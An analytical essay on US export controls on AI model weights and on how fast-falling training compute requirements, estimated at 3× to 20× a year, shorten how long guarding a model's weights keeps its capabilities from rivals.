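# How falling training costs limit what controls on AI model weights can achieve

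## What controls on model weights protect, and the argument that they expire

Model weights are the numbers in an artificial intelligence (AI) model that are set during training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and they determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. Controls on weights are legal duties that apply to these files, such as a duty to protect them from theft or a ban on sending them abroad. Governments have turned to these controls because they worry that a capable model could help a hostile military or make it easier for amateurs to build a chemical or biological weapon. A file is also a definite object that the law can regulate.

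A standing objection is that these controls expire. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls several-fold a year, so a rival who never gains access to the protected weights can eventually train a model with the same abilities. This objection depends on several separate claims about technology, rivals and the value of a delay.

### Why weights are costly to create and easy to copy

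A developer begins with an architecture, a design for a long series of mathematical operations, written in computer code. At this stage the model's outputs are meaningless. During training, the model processes large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm scores its outputs and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve them. Outsiders can often find the architecture and supporting code in public documents or reverse-engineer them, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. But without trained weights, the model they have does nothing useful.

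Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The Bureau set its threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of the AI chips in wide use in early 2025, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need 116 days at full speed, and longer in practice, because no cluster keeps every chip busy all the time. This fits the Bureau's description of thousands of advanced chips working for several months or more.

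Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that basic computer technology is enough to store, copy and send weights, and that after a single leak it would be hard to stop them spreading further. A firm that offers its model over the internet through an application programming interface (API) can block dangerous requests and close accounts. Once the weights leak, anyone who has them can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody can take the model back.

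### What an efficiency gain is

An efficiency gain is a fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, such as a given score on a fixed test. Gains come when researchers find a better architecture or training method, or put together better data. Since more compute gives a higher score, a developer who uses the same amount of compute after a gain can score higher than before. An efficiency gain therefore brings an old capability within reach of poorer actors and also lets the best-funded laboratory go further.

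The gain is usually stated as a factor per year. If a capability takes C operations today and the yearly factor is g, then after t years it takes C/g^t. With a factor of three, picked here only for the arithmetic, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. The cluster of ten thousand chips that once needed 116 days would finish in a little over four, or a cluster of 370 chips could do the job in the original 116. A rival also benefits from cheaper chips, which lower the price of each operation rather than the number of operations.

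The curve doesn't simply shift left, because some methods save more on large runs than on small ones, which also changes its shape. A larger problem is that architectures change, which makes compute a less reliable proxy for capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute a reasonable proxy because more compute goes with better performance when the architecture stays fixed, but it also noted that developers of closed models were getting more capability from the same computing resources through proprietary algorithmic advances.

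### Four kinds of duty

The law can require the holder of a weights file to secure, declare or delete it, and can forbid them to transfer or publish it.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Bureau's regulatory text, includes specific security conditions for data centres that store controlled weights. Operators had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet their staff, and cap the rate at which data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, reviewed API. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires an average of about 63 kilobytes a second. The file's size is therefore an obstacle to a thief using a throttled connection, though not to someone with a portable drive.

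A ban on transfer stops the holder from passing weights to certain countries, firms or people, even if they offer to pay. A ban on publication would stop developers from releasing covered models as open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone may download. Duties to declare or delete apply to weights that someone already holds, and require the holder to tell an authority about them or destroy its copies.

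Whichever duty applies, it covers the particular numbers in a particular file. If a rival trains its own model to the same standard, that model's weights will be different numbers. The rival then has the capability even though nobody has stolen, sent or published the guarded file and its owner has met every duty.

### The American rule of January 2025

The United States wrote two of these duties, security and non-transfer, into its export regulations in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its framework on 15 January, effective 13 January, with a general compliance date of 15 May. Most of the document concerned chips, but it also added export classification 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of advanced closed-weight models, those whose developers have not published the weights.

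The Bureau's explanation of the rule put the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. Anyone who wanted to export the weights of a model above that threshold to any country, or move them on from there, needed a licence, and the Bureau would start from a presumption of denial. An exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or in 18 allied and partner countries and territories keep weights almost anywhere, provided the sites met the security conditions. It did not cover sites in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

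The Bureau also claimed jurisdiction over closed weights trained abroad if they were above the threshold, reasoning that their developers were using chips that depended directly on US technology. A rival's own model could therefore in principle fall under the rule, but however good it was, it would be exempt if better methods had kept its training below 10^26 operations.

The control did not cover published weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, stated that the rule did not inhibit their publication in any way, and the data-centre conditions expressly exempted intentional publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security left published weights out because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best open models less powerful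 than the best closed ones, and thought that for the time being the benefits of open release to small firms and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks. It also added no restrictions on API access, so foreign customers could still use the most advanced models without holding the weights.

Some of the framework's reasoning comes close to the expiry objection. The Bureau did not control models below the threshold because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would have been ineffective. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, another law-firm summary, adds that a closed model weaker than the best open-weight model was exempt even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. A model could therefore leave the scope of 4E091 because somebody published a better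 model's weights. The Bureau also did not promise to deny access permanently. It listed several benefits, including time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights spread globally. It set chip allowances for approved data-centre companies outside the allied group to keep their clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

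Nobody ever enforced the weight control. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department under the new administration said it had told its staff not to enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. The announcement did not repeal the framework, and on 12 May 2026 Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was still legally in effect. Formal repeal came with a new interim rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule removed most of the framework, including 4E091, but kept the worldwide reach of the controls on chips made abroad with US technology.

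The repeal was not a victory for the view that weight controls expire. Commerce had called the policies behind the framework "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to preserve American dominance in AI. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and allied governments. These objections were about the burdens the framework imposed, and most of the framework was about chips. The new rule deals with Chinese and other restricted companies that use advanced chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers chips and servers and does not mention weights.

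### The argument, premise by premise

Doubts about controlling AI software predate the repeal. In *AI Export Controls*, a law-review note, Cremean (2025) argued that many export controls on such software would be ineffective, and that this explains why US agencies had imposed so few. The argument is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires agencies to consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the US, and whether the control would limit its spread. The expiry argument is narrower. It concerns what guarding a model's weights achieves, even if the developer does so perfectly, once others can train an equivalent model. It has five premises.

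1. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls fast. Anyone who denies this must think that a model which is expensive to train today will stay expensive for many years, and so beyond the means of most rivals.

2. The methods and data behind the fall reach rivals. If they do not, the leading developers enjoy the lower compute requirement while everyone else still faces something close to the old one.

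3. Rivals have the remaining inputs, chiefly chips, electricity, skilled staff and money. To reject this is to say that a rival could know the whole recipe and still be unable to carry it out, perhaps because of export controls on chips.

4. What matters is that rivals reach the capability, and not how far behind the leader they are when they do. On the opposite view the danger lies in the gap, and a rival who arrives at an old level of capability after the leader has moved on may have gained little.

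5. The time gained before rivals get there is worth little. Denying this means that even a short delay buys something of value, such as a chance to repair the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

The conclusion is that guarding weights is not worth its cost.

If compute requirements fall, the methods spread and rivals have the chips, then rivals will have an equivalent model after some delay. The guarded model's shelf life is that delay, measured from the model's completion until a named class of rivals can obtain an equivalent without its weights. The shelf life alone doesn't show that the control is a waste. That conclusion also requires the claims about what matters and what time is worth, as well as a figure for the control's cost, which the argument usually leaves unstated. Refuting one premise is enough to defeat the argument, but it doesn't show that any particular control is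 worth its cost.

The meaning of "fast" and "little" also depends on the rival. A state laboratory with half the leader's compute needs the compute requirement to halve only once. A small group with a few hundred chips needs it to halve many times, and may never have the staff or data to train a comparable model. Controls on the same weights can therefore remain useful for much longer against some rivals than others.

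## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling

Nearly all published estimates agree that the compute needed for a fixed capability has been falling several-fold a year, but their central values mostly range from 3× to 20× a year. This difference compounds quickly. In the earlier example, three years at 3× a year reduced a run of 10^26 operations to one that 370 chips could finish in 116 days. Three years at 20× would reduce it to one that a single chip could finish in about 145 days. Nobody has good grounds for assuming that a 20× rate would hold for three years in a row, but even after one year, the compute a rival would need differs almost sevenfold between the two rates.

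### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Writers on AI use "algorithmic progress" for two quantities that can change at different rates. The first, catch-up progress, is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. If one laboratory reaches a test score with 10^25 operations and another reaches the same score a year later with 10^24, catch-up progress over that year was tenfold. Both training runs happened, so anyone who knows their scores, dates and compute can calculate the rate.

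Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability that a given amount of compute can produce. It is harder to measure because it usually requires knowing how older methods would have performed at a scale where nobody used them. For example, nobody spent 10^26 operations on the methods of 2020, so researchers cannot directly compare those methods with today's at that scale. Instead, they train old designs at several small sizes and extrapolate.

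Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier. A laboratory that follows knows that the goal is reachable, and often has some idea how to reach it. It can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model, a method called distillation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't make new ones possible at the same compute. One reason to doubt that catch-up is faster is that if extra compute improves frontier models very little, a better method there can bring the same gain as a very large multiple of compute.

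For weight controls, the rate that matters is catch-up, because it governs how long an existing model's weights stay worth protecting. Frontier progress affects how far ahead the leader has moved by the time others catch up. So when a leading laboratory gets much more out of the same budget than it did a year ago, that alone doesn't show that anyone else can cheaply reproduce its old models.

### Two ways of measuring

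Epoch AI calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". A researcher picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index, and lists the models that reached it by release date, keeping only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots the logarithm of these models' compute against release date and fits a straight line. A slope of one order of magnitude a year means the compute needed falls tenfold each year, and a slope of 1.21 orders means it falls 16×, since 10^1.21 is about 16. The researcher repeats this at other capability levels and takes the median or a weighted mean of the slopes.

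The other method fits one statistical model of capability, compute and date to many AI systems at once. The most detailed recent example is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They first had to build a common scale, because a typical benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) is too hard for old models and too easy for new ones, so it is useful for only a year or two. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's predicted score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, and is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can then be compared on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

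Ho and colleagues then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the capability gained from extra compute under an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. To stay at the same capability, a developer can let ln(compute) fall by Δb/k, so the compute requirement falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

The result depends on k, and estimating k requires models of different sizes built with the same methods and data. The team had enough data for only three such families: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among models that were the most capable of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and exp(1.77) is about 6, so the headline result is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

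Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in k change the estimate a lot. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, the results range from 1×, which means no progress, to 50×.

### The estimates

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen about 3× a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later stages that turn the result into a useful assistant or problem-solver. Epoch AI reports that with updated data, the estimate's 95% interval is 1.5× to 64×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker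 (2025) also estimated 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×, using a statistical model that includes some gains from post-training.

The sixfold figure of December 2025 is one of four central estimates that Ho and colleagues got from largely the same data. When they followed the models with the best recipe at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9× (3× to 40×). Epoch AI lists two more estimates from the same paper, 20× (7× to 40×) from an ordinary regression and 10× (2× to 400×) from direct observation, which is the lines method again.

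Aaron Scher's estimate, also from December 2025, is the highest of the group. Epoch AI reports it as a median of 16× a year, with an overall judgement of 20× and an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Scher combined Epoch AI's training compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, and fitted a trend line at every fifth point of the index. The median slope was 16× a year. A weighted mean, which gave little or no weight to levels with little data, was 57×. The compute requirement halves about every three months at the median rate and about every two at the weighted mean.

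Scher checked the result against two models from the Chinese firm Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and scores higher. That elevenfold fall is equivalent to about 47× a year. One pair proves little, and Scher chose this one partly because both models were near the efficiency frontier at release, but it does show that rates far above 3× a year have occurred.

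Epoch AI reviewed all of these in 2026, and its best guess was 10× a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The review calls the evidence shoddy, but argues that the true figure is still several-fold because different approaches agree on it and individual cases fit. For instance, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Comparing it with how older GPT models' scores rose with compute implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

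The evidence on post-training is the weakest, because developers publish so little about the compute they spend on it. Anthropic once informally estimated the gain at 3× a year. Ho and Berg (2025) found that the early reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, brought a gain of roughly 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks, but this came with one change of method and isn't a yearly rate. If pretraining and post-training each contributed 3× a year independently, the combined gain would be 9× a year, close to Epoch AI's guess. That match is suggestive at most, because the 3× for post-training is Anthropic's informal figure.

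Controlled experiments give lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, they found that better data improved efficiency 12× over the six years and better models improved it 3.7×. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44×, or 1.9× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* similarly compared a modern design with an older one and estimated a gain of 2.23× a year for runs of 10^23 operations. Its largest experiment used 10^18 operations, so this estimate is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

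Experiments of this kind avoid many of the problems of observational data because the experimenter knows exactly how much compute went into each model. But they use models far smaller than those governments want to guard, leave out post-training, and can only test what developers have published. Their results cast doubt on an estimate of 50× more strongly than they support one of 2×.

### Outliers and thin data

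The lines method is very sensitive to individual models. At an index score of 45, it gave a fall of 30,000× a year on Scher's data. Epoch AI mentions a worse case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would be a fall of 5^12, or about 240 million×, a year. The figure is that large because Grok 4 used an unusual amount of compute for its score, not because methods improved that much.

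Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, argued to Scher that the results depended heavily on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Shah suggested reporting separately how fast others catch up with models like those and how fast they catch up with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

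When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the charge as stated was wrong, but preferred the median because the drop in the mean still seemed significant for the removal of two data points. The median also seems better for assessing weight controls, since a guarded model may or may not have been trained wastefully, and the mean gives wastefully trained models a lot of influence.

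Shah also argued that a method is unreliable if it produces 1.2× at one capability level and many thousands at another. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the particular number, but thought most of the results were still well above 3×. Shah also thought 3× was too low for catch-up, so the two ended up close together on this point.

Other faults in the data push in both directions:

- The method selects the cheapest model at each level, so a model whose compute someone has underestimated will set the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis produced a rate of about 200×, largely because of a couple of wrong entries.
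- GPT-4 starts the lines at index scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 because weaker early models are missing from the dataset. Cheaper models had probably reached the lowest of those levels already, which would make the true lines flatter.
- Developers of closed models rarely disclose training compute, so many of the best models are absent. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did and with less compute, which would flatten that line too. Shah nevertheless expected such gaps to make most estimates too low, because an efficient model that is missing can't pull the line down.

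There is also little data at the top of the range, where guarded models are. At index scores of 50 and above, Scher had only two models on each line, a few weeks apart, and gave those levels no weight. The statistical approach gets around this shortage by assuming the same rate at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this assumption, and that requirements might fall faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. Applying any of these factors to a model at 10^26 operations is therefore an extrapolation.

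### What the scores and the compute figures leave out

Newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, or to test questions that leaked into their training data. If so, a new model that matches an older one's score with less compute is the weaker of the two, and catch-up is slower than it looks. Epoch AI makes only a small allowance for this, arguing that models carry over a fair amount of their ability to other tasks. For weight controls, I expect the right allowance to vary by area, because developers seldom tune for the capabilities that worry governments, such as help with a biological weapon.

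The compute figures mostly cover only pretraining. Scher judged that post-training added less than 10%, too little to matter, for the great majority of models in the dataset, with Grok 4 as an exception. That judgement was about models up to September 2025. When developers use a lot of compute for post-training, leaving it out understates the compute used to train a new model and overstates the fall.

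Reasoning models raise a different difficulty because they move part of the compute from training to use. The newer of Alibaba's two models took an eleventh of the compute to train, but it wrote about 60 million tokens (word fragments) to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimated that running the newer model through the index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one. Shah thought training compute used to be a fair proxy for what a capability costs, but no longer is with reasoning models. Scher answered that running costs are small next to the budgets of the actors people worry about, and cited a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each.

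Who is right depends on what the rival wants to do. Paying ten times as much per answer matters little to a group that needs a model's help with one attack, but it does matter to a state that wants to use the model across its armed forces or economy. For such a state, the training figures overstate how fast the capability is becoming affordable.

The statistical models have a weakness of their own, which Parker Whitfill pointed out. One of Epoch AI's earlier models assumed that the quality of methods and data depended only on the date, as if all laboratories were equally good at any given time. Because laboratories differ, this assumption can cause differences between them to be counted as change over time. The resulting estimate could be too high or too low, but Whitfill showed that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the published one. The review calls this potentially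 devastating, and it is the main reason not to rule out a figure as low as 2×.

### Two forecasts and a check against prices

Scher and Shah each forecast the least training compute that any model would have used to score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Their baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from 29 September 2025 that scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations of training. Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a fall of 20×, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's central estimate was 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13×, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 (a 63× fall) to 10^24 (a 4× fall).

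The date has passed, but none of the estimates above is recent enough to settle the matter. Settling it would require knowing the least compute used by any model that scored 65 on the same version of the index. The dispute about method made little difference to the forecasts, though Shah was partly deferring to Scher's data and thought that a fall in the compute needed for an index score would overstate catch-up in the sense that matters.

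Prices offer a partial check, since a model that is smaller for the same ability is usually cheaper to train and run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. The rate was about 3× a year when they adjusted for falling hardware prices and looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on profit margins. Prices per token have fallen much faster, by a median of 37× a year in Scher's data, but newer models use many more tokens per task, so the cost of completing a task has fallen less.

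The 3× rate is for running models, not training them, and the two rates can differ, as the Alibaba pair shows. Still, if training efficiency were improving at 50× a year, one might expect running costs to fall faster than they have. Scher took the price evidence as a small reason to favour lower rates.

### The loss curves of 2026

All of those estimates are based on models from 2025 or earlier. The newest evidence is of a different kind and comes from the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale.

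On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. In the paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that laboratories should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Two days later, the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

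The bend is sharp partly because the earlier stretch was so flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with more compute. If so, the rate after February is no guide to the next few years.

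The measurement may also be unreliable. The blog mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This matters because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

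Anthropic's curve followed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values. Loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. An internal model from November 2026 has reached 0.225. Loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from there to the internal model. The rate of decline therefore roughly doubled, well short of the factor of seven for OpenAI, although comparing end points is crude and Anthropic hasn't released the last model. The two companies used different tests, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

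It is tempting to read a sevenfold acceleration in loss as a sevenfold acceleration in efficiency. The arithmetic doesn't allow it. In the standard description of training, loss falls towards a floor E that no model can get below, and the distance to the floor shrinks as a power of compute:

loss = E + A × compute^(−α).

Under an unchanged recipe, going from loss L1 to a lower loss L2 would then multiply compute by ((L1 − E)/(L2 − E))^(1/α), where E is the loss floor. OpenAI's loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With α set to 0.1 for illustration, that drop corresponds to a 5.6-fold increase in compute if the floor is zero, and about a 580-fold increase if the floor is 0.6. Nobody outside the company can say which floor is closer to the true one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki's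 own post lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with the measure.

Even if the floor were known, measuring the contribution of better methods and data would require dividing out the growth in training compute between the two models. The published curves plot loss against date rather than compute. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which suggests large gains from sources other than bigger runs, but an upper limit isn't enough to calculate a rate.

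Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, as Kaplan stresses. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scores only 137, although its loss is clearly lower than o3's. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the capability of open-weight reasoning models at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole (interval 35% to 75%), so a large share of progress doesn't show up in the loss.

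The acceleration barely shows in capability scores, and METR found no matching jump in the Epoch index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR's researchers have since suggested that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual work.

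Finally, both curves describe frontier models, the best that two very rich companies could build at each date, whereas catch-up depends on the least compute needed to reach a loss that somebody has already achieved. Methods that lower the loss at the frontier may in time also reduce the compute needed for older capabilities. The 2026 data are therefore a reason to lean towards the upper half of the older estimates, but they don't provide a new one.

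### A working range

A reasonable working range for the fall in compute is 3× to 20× a year, with 10× in the middle. The 3× figure matches the historical estimate, the price evidence, and the result from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Epoch AI's best guess is 10×, which is close to several of the variants in the Rosetta Stone paper. Scher's overall estimate is 20×. Rates of 2× and 50×, the ends of Epoch AI's 80% interval, are less likely but can't be excluded.

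| Yearly factor | Requirement halves every | 10^26 operations become, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (outer limit) | 12 months | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× (slow) | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10× (central) | 3.6 months | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 20× (fast) | 2.8 months | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 50× (outer limit) | 2.1 months | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

These factors apply to the final training run of the known model that took the least compute to train at each capability level. A rival also needs compute for experiments, failed runs and data generation. Unless it is among the world's most efficient developers, it will reach each level in the table later than the date shown.

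## How long a guarded model stays out of reach

When a rival will match a guarded model depends on how fast compute requirements fall, how much compute the rival can use, and how soon it learns the methods. A rival that can download somebody else's model doesn't have to train one.

A model's shelf life starts when its training ends rather than when it is released, because a thief could copy the weights from then on. It ends when the rivals in question can obtain an equivalent, meaning a model that is as good as the guarded one at whatever the control is meant to withhold. For example, a model that writes software as well as the guarded one but is much worse at breaking into networks is an equivalent if the control is aimed at economic competitors, but not if it is aimed at hackers. Rivals can obtain an equivalent by downloading it or training it themselves. Opening an account with the guarded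 model's developer doesn't count, because the developer can still refuse requests. One model has several shelf lives at once because rivals differ so much in their means.

### Three end points

A control on model weights usually fails first against the rivals with the most money. Once a state laboratory or a large company has trained an equivalent model, guarding the weights no longer keeps the capability from that rival, though it may still keep it from everyone else.

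When any developer publishes an equivalent open-weight model, the control no longer keeps that capability from anyone able to run the model, including groups that could never have trained one. As with a leak, nobody can undo this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and which the company had no way to recall. The British government's AI Security Institute likewise describes the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

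By the time a small group can afford to train an equivalent of the guarded model, every richer developer has been able to do so for longer, and only one of those developers needs to publish its weights. The small group's own training run therefore matters only if all the richer developers keep their equivalents closed. That could happen. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. But American developers also release weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, lists Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026, as the leading American open-weight model.

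The phrase "able to run that model" excludes some people. According to *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (James, 2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model so far when it came out. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes. Holding it in memory would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. No home computer has nearly that much memory, but a group can rent chips by the hour. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another large Chinese model by downloading its weights from a public website and running them on cloud servers (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

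Someone who wants the same performance at home has to wait until a much smaller model is as good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. The year is counted from the frontier model's release, so it includes the wait for the first large open-weight equivalent.

### The time to retrain

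For a rival that has to train its own model, a simple formula gives the wait. Suppose the guarded model took C operations to train, and the rival can spend B operations on its final training run. The compute needed for the capability falls by a factor g each year, and new methods take d years to reach the rival. At time t, in years after the guarded model's completion, the rival is using the methods of time t − d, so it needs C/g^(t−d) operations. It can start as soon as this equals B:

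C/g^(t−d) = B, which gives t = d + ln(C/B)/ln(g).

The rival then has to run the training, which adds its own length to the wait.

The table sets d to zero, as if every improvement reached the rival immediately, and leaves out the length of the run. The columns for 3, 10 and 20 cover the working range from the previous section. The sixfold rate is Ho and colleagues' main estimate, and 60 is close to the highest average that Scher found. In the lower two rows, the rival's budget is assumed to double every year.

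| Rival's compute budget | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of C | 25 months | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| One hundredth of C | 50 months | 31 | 24 | 18 | 13 |
| One tenth of C, doubling yearly | 15 months | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| One hundredth of C, doubling yearly | 31 months | 22 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so having little compute delays a rival less than one might expect. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. Uncertainty about g affects the wait more. A rival with a tenth of the compute waits just over two years at the slow end of the working range and nine months at the fast end.

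If the rival's budget grows by a factor h each year, the condition becomes B × h^t = C/g^(t−d), and the wait is

t = (ln(C/B) + d × ln(g))/(ln(g) + ln(h)).

If new methods reach a rival without delay, the wait depends on g and h only through their product. A rival whose computing budget doubles each year while requirements fall to a third waits exactly as long as one whose budget stays flat while requirements fall to a sixth. The budget can grow through more spending or cheaper chips, and this growth shortens the wait most when methods improve slowly.

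A rival with a fixed set of chips can partly choose how long its training run lasts, by starting early and training for longer or by waiting for better methods and training for less time. Each day of delay shortens a run of r years by r × ln(g) days, so waiting lets the rival finish sooner as long as r is greater than 1/ln(g). The run that finishes earliest lasts about 11 months at g = 3 and about five months at g = 10. A poor rival therefore needs several months more than the table shows.

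When B is at least as large as C, the rival has no reason to wait for requirements to fall. The logarithm drops out, leaving only the delay in learning the methods and the training time. A budget larger than C can also make up for outdated methods. At g = 10, a rival six months behind could close the gap by using about 3.2 times as much compute. Falling training costs therefore have almost no effect on whether a weight control works against such a rival.

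Companies with similar budgets reach the same level at about the same time. UK AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. Neither company had waited for the other to finish, but the formula assumes that the rival starts only when it can afford to match a finished model. It can therefore overstate the wait when two developers work towards the same level in parallel.

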